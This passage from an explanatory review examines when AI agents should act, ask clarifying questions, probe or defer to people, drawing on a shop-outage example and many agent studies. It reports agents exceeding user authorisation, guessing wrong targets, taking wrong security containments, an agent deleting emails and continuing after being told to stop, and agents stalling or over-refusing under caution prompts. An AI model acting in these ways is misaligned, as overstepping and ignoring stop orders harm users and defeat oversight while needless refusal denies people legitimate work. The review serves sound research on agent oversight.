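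Lin and colleagues report that common confidence-based methods for training a model to make this comparison may fail to find the best combination of model and deferral rule, even with unlimited data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) addresses this by adding "defer" to the answers the model can choose. The method can also give less weight to cases the expert gets right, so that the model learns more from the cases the expert gets wrong. It requires records of how people decided similar cases, which are scarce for unfamiliar outages.

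The information an agent supplies can change who should decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves that advice is worth paying for exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. Suppose an error costs 100. A database specialist costs 10 to consult and is wrong 5% of the time, for an expected total of 15. A general engineer costs 5 but is wrong 12% of the time, for a total of 17. If the agent spends 2 collecting the relevant logs, and they reduce the general engineer's error rate to 4%, that total falls to 11 and the general engineer becomes the better choice.

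### Choosing a question

Asking a clarifying question leaves the agent in control. One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain exceeds the cost of the interaction:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Suppose the shop's operator tells the agent to clean up the old orders and send a report. The agent is 90% sure that "clean up" means delete rather than archive, but it has no idea whether the report should be a spreadsheet or a PDF. Asking about the format gains 1 bit of information, while asking about deletion gains only 0.47 bits. An agent that chooses questions by information gain would therefore ask about the format, even though a mistaken deletion would be much worse.

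Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, include the stakes by comparing the best decision before and after an answer:

value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops when no question is worth that burden. Suppose deleting orders the operator wanted to keep is a loss of 1,000, archiving orders that should have been deleted is a loss of 20, and redoing the report is a loss of 2. If there is a 10% chance that the operator wants to keep the orders, deleting them has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and archiving them has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Without asking, the agent would therefore archive them.

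| Question | Information gain | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or archive? | 0.47 bits | 18 |
| Spreadsheet or PDF? | 1 bit | 1 |

If each question takes 5 units of the operator's time, only the one about deletion is worth asking. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The language model itself estimated what the user wanted and how they would answer, so errors in those estimates carry over to the calculated value of each question. The method also plans only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

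*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much the answer raises the probability the model gives to the user's true goal. Calculating the score requires knowing that goal, so it suits training better than live use.

### Asking when several options survive

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, KnowNo, for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model writes four possible next steps for the robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the program treats those above a threshold as plausible. If only one option is plausible, the robot acts on it, and if several are, it asks a person to choose.

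Conformal prediction sets the threshold. The experimenters collect 400 practice scenarios and record the probability the model assigns to the right option in each. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic formula sets the threshold so that the right option passes in at least 341 of the 400. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter setting so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the practice scenarios they happened to draw.

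Suppose the threshold is 0.15, there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.25, both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl exceeds it, so the robot puts that one in the microwave.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The success-rate guarantee doesn't require a well-calibrated model, because a worse model asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and PaLM-2L in 67%.

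The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the practice ones, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability, and outages often lack even that. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it.

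Even when these assumptions hold, the 85% is an average over scenarios, so the success rate could be much lower in an unusual one. The guarantee also counts all failures equally, whether the robot misplaces a toy or microwaves a metal bowl.

### How much stepping in would help

A more general rule compares what would happen if somebody stepped in with what would happen if the agent carried on. The difference is the intervention advantage:

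advantage of an intervention = expected utility if it happens now − expected utility if the agent continues

If the utility already includes the downsides of intervening, intervening makes sense when its advantage is positive, and the best option has the largest advantage. Chow's rule is the special case in which abstaining is the only alternative and has a fixed utility. The advantage then rises with the risk of failure, so a threshold on risk is enough to decide.

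*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a risk threshold can fail for agents. In its example, two attempts have the same risk score of 0.82. The agent should hand over the first, which an expert could still rescue, and stop the second, which can no longer succeed whoever takes over. Recalibrating the score can't separate them because both would get the same new score.

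Researchers replayed small agents in the simulated household ALFWorld to a chosen point, and from there tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They then calculated regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best option. Using a threshold on predicted failure gave an average regret of 0.51. Training the predictor on the utility of intervening instead, with everything else unchanged, reduced regret to 0.09. Among attempts with a failure score above 0.7, the best option was to hand over in 46% and to quit in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the regret from using it.

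The expert in that comparison was ideal, so a further test used GPT-5.4 as the expert on 300 new tasks. The controller trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35% of attempts and succeeded in 45%, while the controller based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, so they depend on the task and on how much the intervention can achieve.

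Stepping in can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write p for the share of attempts that would fail if left alone, r for the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d for the share of successful attempts that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, interventions rescued about 12% of failing attempts and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 82%. The agent was failing about 89% of the time, which is above break-even, and in the full test of 202 tasks, the best kind of intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

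On factual questions, where agents usually succeeded, the same approach did harm or made little difference. The program that predicted failure had an AUROC of 0.94, yet intervening on its predictions cut one model's success rate from 64% to below 39%. The interventions were only warnings or instructions to undo the last action and try again, so a capable person taking over might do less damage. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of about 50 tasks before allowing any automatic intervention.

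The advantage is hard to measure during a real outage because nobody can replay the outage with a different decision. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) instead randomises interventions at fixed points, such as proposed tool calls or failed code submissions. But a useful moment to intervene may depend on what the agent says, such as when it makes an overconfident statement. The method also hasn't been tested on frontier agents yet.

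### Restarting the database

Suppose the shop's agent is 80% sure that restarting the database will fix the outage, and a wrong restart costs 100. Restarting at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Asking the operator to check the diagnosis costs 10 and leaves a 5% chance of a wrong restart. A probe, such as restarting one spare copy of the database, costs 2 and leaves a 6% chance.

total cost = cost of the option + chance of a wrong restart × cost of a wrong restart

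| Choice | Cost of the option | Chance of a wrong restart | Total if a wrong restart costs 100 | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 0 | 20% | 20 | 200 |
| Ask the operator | 10 | 5% | 15 | 60 |
| Probe first | 2 | 6% | 8 | 62 |

Probing is best at the lower stake and asking is best at the higher one, even though the agent is 80% confident in both cases. Restarting at once is best only when the loss from a wrong restart is less than about 14. Above that, probing is best until the loss reaches 800. Beyond 800, asking is best because probing's extra percentage point of risk outweighs the 8 saved by not asking.

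At a stake of 1,000, asking and probing cost almost the same. If the probe left a 5.7% chance of error instead of 6%, it would cost 59 and beat asking. A shop is unlikely to know its error rates that precisely. Restarting at once would cost more than three times as much as either, so the agent can rule that out with much more confidence.

The agent can also probe first and ask only if the result is unclear. Suppose 70% of probes give a clear result that leaves a 2% chance of error. The other 30% must then leave about a 15% chance of error for the overall figure to be 6%. If the agent asks the operator only in those unclear cases, the expected cost at a stake of 1,000 is:

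2 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 34

This is much lower than the cost of always asking or relying on the probe alone, provided the operator's error rate is still 5% in the unclear cases, which may be harder than average.

So far we have assumed that the 80% is correct. If the agent is less sure of it, and the real chance that a restart will work could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the costs are as follows.

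| Real chance that a restart will work | Restart now, stake 100 | Ask, stake 100 | Restart now, stake 1,000 | Ask, stake 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 500 | 60 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 300 | 60 |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 200 | 60 |
| 85% | 15 | 15 | 150 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 100 | 60 |

At a stake of 1,000, asking is better throughout the range, because restarting makes sense only above 94%. The agent can decide to ask without refining its estimate. At a stake of 100, the break-even point is 85%, so part of the range favours restarting and part favours asking.

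If every value in the range seems equally likely, the average is 70% and restarting has an expected loss of 30, which is more than the loss from asking. If the agent can't say how likely the values are, it can compare how much worse each choice could turn out than the other. Restarting could lose up to 35 more than asking, while asking could lose at most 5 more than restarting. Both methods favour asking, although a best guess of 90% would have favoured restarting.

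The table assumes that the operator's 5% error rate doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which is plausible if the operator checks independently. If the operator were wrong 15% of the time, asking would cost 25 at the lower stake, more than restarting at 80% confidence. A probe may also be less reliable when the diagnosis is weak. If it always removes 70% of the errors, a 15% chance of error remains when the agent is only 50% sure, and probing would cost 17, slightly more than asking an operator with a 5% error rate.

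### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting the database takes it offline for a few minutes and may also erase what was in memory, including evidence of the fault. Deleting orders or emailing every customer is even harder to undo. Lin and colleagues note that two attempts with the same chance of failure can differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. For example, opening the wrong file is much easier to reverse than emailing the wrong person.

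*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula like the one in the restart example to choose how closely to check each action. It also limits the options based on whether the action is reversible. An agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), but an irreversible action with serious consequences may need a person's approval.

In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, 14% of actions were irreversible. When the system ranked actions only by how likely they were to fail, 14.75% of tasks had a serious harmful effect. *CASEL* reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. When the system could only verify actions, without the sandbox or human approval, the figure was 15.53%. A simpler rule that multiplied the chance of failure by the consequence did slightly better than *CASEL*, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. The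 simulation assumed how well each safeguard works, so the results compare the rules but don't show how much harm they would prevent in a real company.

Before an agent starts, an operator can also limit what it can do. For example, the shop could let the agent restart programs but not delete records. Lin and colleagues point out that such coarse limits can reduce the worst possible harm even when the agent's confidence in individual actions is unreliable.

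### The cost of waiting

The outage continues while the agent waits for an answer. In the restart example with a stake of 100, asking costs 5 less than restarting at once, so restarting is better if the wait costs the shop more than 5. With a stake of 1,000, restarting is better only if the wait costs more than 140. But if the probe gives an immediate result, it is cheaper than asking once the wait costs more than 2.

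Waiting to ask is costly in another way, because the agent may have built its work on the wrong assumption by the time it gets an answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on the missing information)

Researchers removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. The table shows the chance that an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts at a tool-use task.

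| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in full instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that didn't know the goal benefited greatly from an early answer but not from one 70% of the way through. A very late answer about the data source left agents worse off than no answer, perhaps because they tried to redo work with few steps remaining. Each kind of missing information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the small differences may be due to chance. Late answers sometimes helped, as on software tasks with a missing rule or limit, where agents did better with the information 90% of the way through than without it (0.68 against 0.56).

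Asking too early can also interrupt someone unnecessarily, since the agent might have found the answer by reading a file. Lin and colleagues compare the decision to optimal stopping, the problem of when to stop gathering information and commit. Each further step may show whether help is needed, but it may also be impossible to undo. An agent can therefore explore while its steps are easy to reverse, and ask before taking one that is not.

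### When a probe is not harmless

The restart example assumes that a probe costs 2 and does no other damage. Nobody can be sure of that in a complex domain, because the probe acts on a connected system whose behaviour is unpredictable. For example, restarting one copy of the database moves its traffic to the other copies, which may already be close to their limit.

Even a small chance of harm can change the decision. At a stake of 100, the probe costs 8 and asking costs 15. If the probe also had a 0.7% chance of setting off a wider failure costing 1,000, its expected cost would rise by 7, making it equal to the cost of asking. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.7%, the shop would need about 430 comparable probes in a row without such a failure. A hundred harmless probes would show only that the chance is probably below 3%.

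A probe can also be too small to reveal the problem. Suppose the agent tries the shorter wait on 1% of checkout requests during the evening rush before applying it to all of them. Those 10 requests per second time out, and retries turn them into 40, so the total rises only from 1,000 to 1,030 per second, which the database can handle. The agent learns that the shorter wait makes requests fail, but not that the retries would overload the database and stop people logging in. If it ran the same probe on a quiet morning, it would find nothing wrong.

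The result may be misleading for other reasons. If the agent restarts a copy of the database just as the evening rush ends, answers will get faster whether or not the restart helped. Leaving a similar copy alone for comparison makes the agent less likely to credit the restart wrongly. Several agents probing at once can also obscure each other's results.

These objections apply more strongly to some probes than to others. Reading a setting, such as the checkout program's time limit, is usually safer than changing one, but some reads can also do harm. A search through millions of orders, for example, would add load to an already slow database. Testing on a separate copy of the system protects customers, but the copy lacks their traffic, so it may not reproduce the fault. If the agent has to change the live system, it can limit the change to a few customers, set it to reverse automatically,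 and decide beforehand what result would make it stop. If it can't limit the possible damage, it has reason to ask the operator before probing.

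## Whether agents hold back in practice

An agent that weighs its confidence against the harm a mistake could do should become more cautious as the stakes rise. In most of the experiments below, agents could act but lacked some of the evidence or instructions they needed. They often acted anyway, and higher stakes made little difference. Agents also asked needless questions and sometimes did nothing when they should have acted.

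### A simulated security incident

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent defends a company's computers during an attack. The attacker, played by another language model, sends a deceptive email, logs in with stolen details, moves to other machines, reaches the company's data and tries to copy it out. The agent has 15 steps to respond. It can investigate by reading logs, emails and alerts, and it can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking an internet domain or resetting a user's account. Containing the wrong target also causes damage, because isolating a healthy server can take a working service offline.

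Four models each played 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

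The evidence column counts an action only if the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about that particular target. Depending on the model, 46% to 62% of containment actions did not meet this standard.

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took about 0.43 containment actions against unrelated targets for every correct one. Suppose an agent isolates the laptop that the attacker is using, then blocks a supplier's domain because it appeared in the same logs. The agent would get full marks on a test that only checked whether it had found the attacker, but the company would lose contact with its supplier.

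Barnes treats Sonnet 4.5 as partly restrained because it investigated for longer and had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment. But much of the difference in wrong containments comes from Sonnet acting in fewer episodes. It contained something in 62.5% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 45%, so 72% of the episodes in which it acted included a wrong containment, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek. Sonnet first acted more than six steps later than GPT-5.2, yet the two models had checked their targets about equally often. An agent that waits longer may spend the extra time reading about something other than its target.

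Sonnet also took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, even though an attack was under way. The scoring gave a point for each right containment and took away half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but did not penalize letting the attack continue. Barnes chose this scoring to measure wrong actions first, and warns that the total score is not enough to judge whether a model is ready for use. If losing the customer database would do far more harm than losing a server for an hour, acting quickly, as GPT-5.2 did, might be the better policy.

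Each model played only 40 episodes, so Sonnet's true rate, measured at 45%, could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between Sonnet and Gemini could be. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. No human analysts played the same episodes for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all four. Barnes calls the problem poor calibration, but the study measured the models' actions and not their stated probabilities, so it can't show whether a model was overconfident or had doubts and acted anyway.

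### Guessing what the operator meant

Sometimes the instruction itself leaves out information the agent needs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting an old branch of code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The task environment and the right action stayed the same across versions.

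| | Exact target | Vaguest target | Contained system | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Of those, did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Of those, acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 37.6% |

When the target was vague, agents acted only slightly less often, but they chose a wrong target in three-quarters of the runs in which they acted. They usually picked something plausible from the surrounding files and carried on. Raising the possible damage had almost no effect on whether they acted. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas there is no particular missing fact to ask about when the only problem is danger. The experiment tested only two levels of danger, so a blunter warning might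 have worked better.

Agents most often went beyond the intended scope on jobs that changed shared systems. They did so in 59.8% of deployment and traffic runs and 77.2% of infrastructure, capacity and monitoring runs, compared with at most 38% for other kinds of job. The online shop's outage also involved a shared system, because one program's time limit affected everything that used the database. However, Ji and colleagues switched off the usual requests for approval, and most of the models they tested were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

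Models that plan a robot's movements also tend to guess. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that should lead a robot to express doubt or ask for clarification. One instruction refers to "the wooden block" when there are several on the table, and another is to put a keyboard inside a cup.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, held back on 16.5%. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing from the scene but 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning made models less likely to hold back. Yeke and colleagues think the extra reasoning may help a model invent a workaround.

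The models in this experiment wrote plans from a single photograph. They could not look around, and no robot carried out the plans. In 287 of the failures, GPT-5.4 planned to search for the object first, which could be a sensible, harmless probe if the plan allowed for not finding it. The largest group, 964 failures, involved choosing one of several possible targets without asking. Choosing without asking matters more when the targets are medicines than when they are wooden blocks.

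### Going beyond the operator's permission

An agent can also understand the task and still do something the operator never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of this and develops them into 286 test tasks. In one, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. It also finds the right fix, so the run would pass a test of task completion.

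The researchers, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 configuration.

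Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3% of runs) as at high effort (19.1%). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' finding that agents respond weakly to the stakes.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to tempt agents, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. The same is true of the 19.5% that *SNARE* (2026) reports for coding agents, because its scenarios were designed to provoke overstepping. However, Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand for each task, so they may have missed others.

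Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they did not. The association remained after adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so some other feature of those runs may explain both why they asked and why they overstepped less often. The simulated user also refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it.

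Stating the limits clearly can help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on matched tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The agent never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Qu and colleagues worry that the statement makes such tests too easy, because the agent can follow the text without working out the limits for itself. That is also a good reason for operators to include the statement if they only want to protect their files.

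An agent may break even a clear limit during a long task. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the rule while condensing the mail to fit its working memory. It started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. A restriction on the email account would not have depended on the agent's memory.

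### Missed questions and wasted questions

An agent that asks questions can still ask the wrong ones. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several necessary pieces of information from each of 300 software and database tasks, or made them unclear. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. Many of the gaps become apparent only after work has begun. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, and they had to resolve every gap to complete a task.

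In the table, success means completing a task at least once in three attempts. A question is useful if it addresses one of the gaps.

| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
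| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

An agent can ask unnecessary questions and still fail to ask necessary ones. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the gaps, yet the simulated person received nearly four questions for each useful one. GPT-5.4 wasted fewer questions but usually filled the gaps with its own assumptions.

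Trinh and colleagues combine the two rates into one score, called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × (share of questions that are useful) × (share of gaps covered) / (sum of the two shares)

An agent that asks 50 questions, of which only four are useful, and covers four of five gaps scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 0.15. Claude scored 0.575 on the database tasks. The formula gives equal weight to missed gaps and wasted questions, which may not suit an operator who would rather answer ten unnecessary questions than lose a database.

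Success rates are low partly because an agent has to ask about every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four independent gaps would ask about all four in only 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's success rate of 39.3% on the database tasks. Modest improvements in noticing each gap could raise success considerably, and Trinh and colleagues did improve a smaller model through training. Their count of wasted questions may be too high because the simulated person rejected any question that didn't match a gap on a prepared list, even a sensible one.

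Separating the decision to ask from the work itself can improve an agent's questions. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used a team of agents that handled the search for missing information separately from writing the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team solved 69.4% of software tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The team asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

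Later work suggests that this method still often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that looks broadly for possible questions, then filters out redundant or irrelevant ones. In tests with models including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, with a limit of five questions per task, the system was better than Edwards and Schuster's method at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid wasted ones. The filter resembles the rule that a question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action.

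How often an agent asks questions also depends on the program that runs the model. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. So when an agent asks few questions, it may be because it is rarely uncertain or because the program makes it hard to ask.

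### How often Claude Code asks its users

Evidence from real use is more encouraging, though harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the data, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

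Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

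The increase with complexity suggests that Claude Code has some sense of when it needs help. But complex tasks also involve more choices, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them would show the same increase. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may prompt some of them. The data also don't show how often Claude Code failed to ask when it should have, which was the main weakness found in the tests by Trinh and colleagues.

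These sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 the company changed the default on most plans to a mode in which a classifier screens the agent's actions, so current users may see a different pattern.

In a separate Anthropic sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still nearly 8,000 actions. Most everyday mistakes may therefore be repairable, whereas the researchers who found high error rates chose to test situations where a wrong action would matter.

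### When agents hold back too much

Fewer of these experiments measure excessive caution, but the tests by Ji and colleagues give some indication of it. When the instruction named an exact target, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 still took no action in about 35% of runs, although some of those instructions were vague about what to do with the target. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run in 25.7% of all its runs, without finishing the job or asking a clear question. During an outage, this would leave the operator with an idle agent and no clear question to answer.

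Attempts to make agents more careful can make this worse, and a one-sided test won't reveal it. Yeke and colleagues added a policy to the prompt that presented holding back as a valid response. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics then held back 90.8% of the time, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini held back 88.3% of the time, up from 15.4%. But holding back was the correct response to every instruction, so a robot that refused them all would have scored 100%.

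Suppose the new prompt makes a robot refuse 90% of bad instructions and 20% of good ones. If 50 of the next 1,000 instructions are bad, the robot will rightly refuse 45 of them and needlessly refuse 190 of the other 950. About four in five refusals would be mistakes, and the owner might well remove the prompt. Yeke and colleagues didn't include instructions that the robot should have carried out, so the 20% is invented. Adding them would show whether the prompt helps the robot recognise bad instructions or just makes it less willing to act.

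## Wording the report and how readers interpret it

An agent that flags a problem has to describe it to an operator who has seen none of the logs and may have only two minutes to read. The wording affects what the operator does next, so even an honest report can be useless if it is poorly worded.

### The same outage reported twice

Suppose the shop's agent writes this at 18:20, a quarter of an hour after the trouble began:

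> There may be an issue with the database, and it's possible that this is affecting logins. I'm not completely sure, and further investigation might be needed.

All of this is true. But the operator can't tell how likely a database fault is, what else could explain the failure, or whether to do anything tonight. The agent could instead build on the flag described earlier, adding a probability for each cause, a safe next step and a deadline:

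| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observed | Customers can't log in. Since 18:05, database answers have taken 0.6 seconds instead of the usual 0.2. The database log records queries as successful that the checkout log records as failed. |
| Possible causes | A recent change to a program that uses the database, 45%. A network delay, 20%. A fault in the database itself, 10%. Something not on this list, 25%. |
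| Quality of the evidence | Good for the slow answers, which a test query confirmed. Weak for the cause, because only three past outages look similar. |
| Not checked | The checkout program's settings and recent edits. I don't have access to them. |
| What would change this | If checkout stops waiting before 0.6 seconds, a recent change becomes about 90% likely. If it still waits two seconds, about 10%. |
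| Safest next step | Someone with access reads checkout's time limit, which alters nothing. Please don't restart the database yet, because that could erase evidence. |
| Decision needed by | 19:40. Traffic usually peaks at 20:00, and the standby checkout takes 15 minutes to start. |

The observations come first because they stay true even if the diagnosis is wrong, and a reader who knows more than the agent can draw a different conclusion from them. The developer who shortened the wait might recognise the problem from the observations alone. The probabilities show that the leading explanation is more likely to be wrong than right. The operator can see from the list of unchecked items that the agent didn't look at the recent edits, so nobody assumes it looked and found nothing.

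Stating what would change the assessment also lets the operator check that the numbers fit together. The current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Here the agent must think there is about a 44% chance of finding a short time limit:

0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 10% ≈ 45%

If the agent had written that either result would raise the figure above 60%, the figure should already have been above 60%.

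The deadline helps an operator handling several alarms. If the operator has authorised a default action, the agent can include it in the report, for example "I will start the standby checkout at 19:40 unless somebody objects."

The experiments below each varied one or two features of the wording or display, and none tested this whole format. Most participants were members of the public answering medical or trivia questions, not engineers on call.

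### What "likely" means to a reader

Readers attach different numbers to the same probability word. This is a drawback of using words instead of percentages, which some people distrust for unfamiliar events. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

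Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable", give or take 12 points. The US intelligence agencies now have a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for written analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a different one. The last column below shows how people read the words without a scale. Its figures come from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines results from earlier studies. The figure for "likely" is instead the average from a single 1967 study that the paper cites.

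| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | 85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 72% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | 12% |

An agent that follows ICD 203 could correctly call a 40% risk of losing orders "unlikely", but the average reader would take the word to mean 20%. Under the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" would be the wrong word for a 40% risk.

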